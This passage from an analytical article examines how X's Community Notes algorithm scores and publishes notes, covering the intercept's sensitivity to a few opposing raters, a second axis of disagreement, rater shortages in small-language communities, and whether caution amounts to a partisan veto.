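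The intercept can give those few objections a lot of weight. Suppose a note has an average number of ratings, with 92% from raters at +0.5 and 8% from raters at −0.5, all of average leniency. If everyone approves, its intercept is 0.47. If just over a quarter of the smaller side object, or about 2% of all the raters, it falls below 0.40. In this example, one rating from the smaller side affects the intercept as much as seven from the larger side. The minimum would be much less sensitive here, since nearly three quarters of the smaller side still approve.

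Chuai and colleagues tested the effect of polarized ratings by rerunning X's published code without them. When they left out the ratings that similar and dissimilar raters gave after display, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially, while those of the surviving notes fell slightly. Leaving out only the dissimilar raters' ratings raised the scores of both groups, but more for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers conclude that a small number of opponents contributed directly to the notes' disappearance.

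The rerun supports that conclusion, but removing critics from almost any scoring system will raise the scores. A fairer comparison would also remove the same number of unfavourable ratings from other people. The reported results are changes in scores rather than the number of notes that would have stayed public, so they don't show what share of the 30.2% disappeared because of dissimilar raters.

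Some notes would probably have disappeared without any backlash. X displays a note when its estimated score crosses the threshold, and some notes cross it because their early estimates are too high by chance. As more ratings arrive, their scores tend to fall back towards their true values. The notes that disappeared did have lower estimated helpfulness and were more polarized than those that survived. X's current system gives provisionally helpful notes a waiting period to gather more ratings, which should prevent some of these reversals.

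### A second axis of disagreement

In the Birdwatch pilot, a second factor hardly improved the model's predictions. *Two Fault Lines*, which uses far more data, finds a clearer benefit. The second factor reduced the error on held-out ratings from .309 to .290, while a third barely helped.

The researchers tested whether the second axis was more than a label for certain topics by estimating raters' positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both subjects, even more than their positions on the first axis did. The researchers interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, but they inferred this from the topics at its extremes and did not measure trust directly. Part of the axis may reflect region or language.

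Notes that divide raters on this axis are published much less often. The researchers took notes with at least 100 ratings, selected the fifth that divided raters least politically, and sorted these by their position on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes closest to zero and 11.7% of those farthest from it. Without a minimum number of ratings, the figures were 45.8% and 2.7%. A lack of ratings accounts for part of the difference, but even among notes with at least 100 ratings, those closest to zero were published about six times as often as those farthest from it.

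X's model uses only one axis, but these notes also had low intercepts when the researchers fitted two, so a two-axis model wouldn't publish them under the current threshold either. Suppose 90% of the people who trust institutions like a note, but only 50% of those who distrust them do. If the two groups are equally large on both the political left and right, the note has 70% approval on each side, which is below the 80% needed with average leniency. The objections lower the intercept even though X's model has no axis for trust in institutions.

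A second axis would give X more information about who supports such a note, but X would still have to choose a rule. It could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept agreement across either one, which would be looser and might let through notes that one political side rejects.

### Small language communities

A note can also fail because one side supplies too few raters. X requires at least four supporters on each side of the political axis. In *Two Fault Lines*, the median number of ratings was 37 for all notes and 19 for notes in Greek script. If each rater has a 10% chance of being from one side, and everyone on that side approves, the chance of getting at least four supporters from that side is about 51% with 37 ratings and 12% with 19.

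To separate this problem from the effect of the score, the researchers calculated what each language's publication rate would be if its notes had the same distribution of rating counts as notes worldwide.

| Language or script | Median ratings per note | Actual publication rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
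| Arabic | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Korean | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

After the adjustment, the Greek rate is close to the worldwide one, and only Hindi, of the ten groups studied, remains clearly below it. The researchers therefore recommend recruiting more raters in small languages instead of lowering the threshold. A lower threshold could make manipulation easier where a coordinated group needs few members.

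The Greek result is based on only 1,921 notes and hides a mixed pattern. Greek notes did worse than average at every level below 100 ratings and better above it. The adjustment corrects for the total number of ratings but not for how they divide between the two political sides, so it supports the idea that these communities lack raters but doesn't show that one side in particular is missing.

### Precision or a veto?

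Publication rates may be low because the designers would rather miss some good notes than publish poor ones. Notes about scams do well, as do heavily rated notes that divide nobody. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers reached "Helpful" status, a clearly higher rate than for notes in general. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, analysed more than a year of data in *The trust consensus paradox* and found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. Publishing notes that one side rejects could put that trust at risk.

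But a preference for precision doesn't by itself explain why notes on contested topics do so much worse. Scoring notes by the intercept counts partisan objections as a sign of poor quality, which a platform could avoid while still demanding stronger evidence for every note. Counting objections this way works when people object because a note is wrong or badly written, but fails when they object because it corrects their own side. Wojcik and colleagues recognised the risk that the system would select notes well only on trivial topics, although they reported seeing good notes on contentious ones.

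There is some evidence of the second kind of objection. Chuai and colleagues found that dissimilar raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, so weak sourcing doesn't explain their reaction. Their ratings also worsened for notes citing left-leaning or politically neutral sources, but did not clearly change for notes citing right-leaning ones. A note can still misuse a good source, and the data can't separate honest disagreement from coordinated voting.

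The election figures give a rough idea of how many good notes a veto could block. If election notes were as good as other notes and had as many ratings, disagreement would have kept about half of the publishable ones off X during the American election, and about a quarter during each of the other three. If election notes were worse on average, fewer good notes would have been lost. Simulations by Truong and colleagues also suggest that the algorithm suppresses many good notes, but the researchers decided which notes were good.

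Failing to publish an accurate note does measurable harm. When Twitter randomly varied whether people saw published notes in 2022, those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the tweet. Waiting for raters to agree reduces this benefit even when a note is eventually published. In early 2025, half of the notes that reached "Helpful" status did so more than 15 hours after the original post, while *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* puts the half-life of reposts at about six hours.

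The records support both readings. The designers chose to be cautious, and on contested topics that caution gives a dissatisfied side something close to a veto. It is unknown how often the veto stops an accurate note, because none of these studies independently checked a representative sample of unpublished notes. Fact-checkers could do this with notes that have at least 50 ratings, since these are less likely to have gone unpublished for lack of raters. They would need to judge the notes without seeing the ratings, and compare contested topics with uncontested ones.
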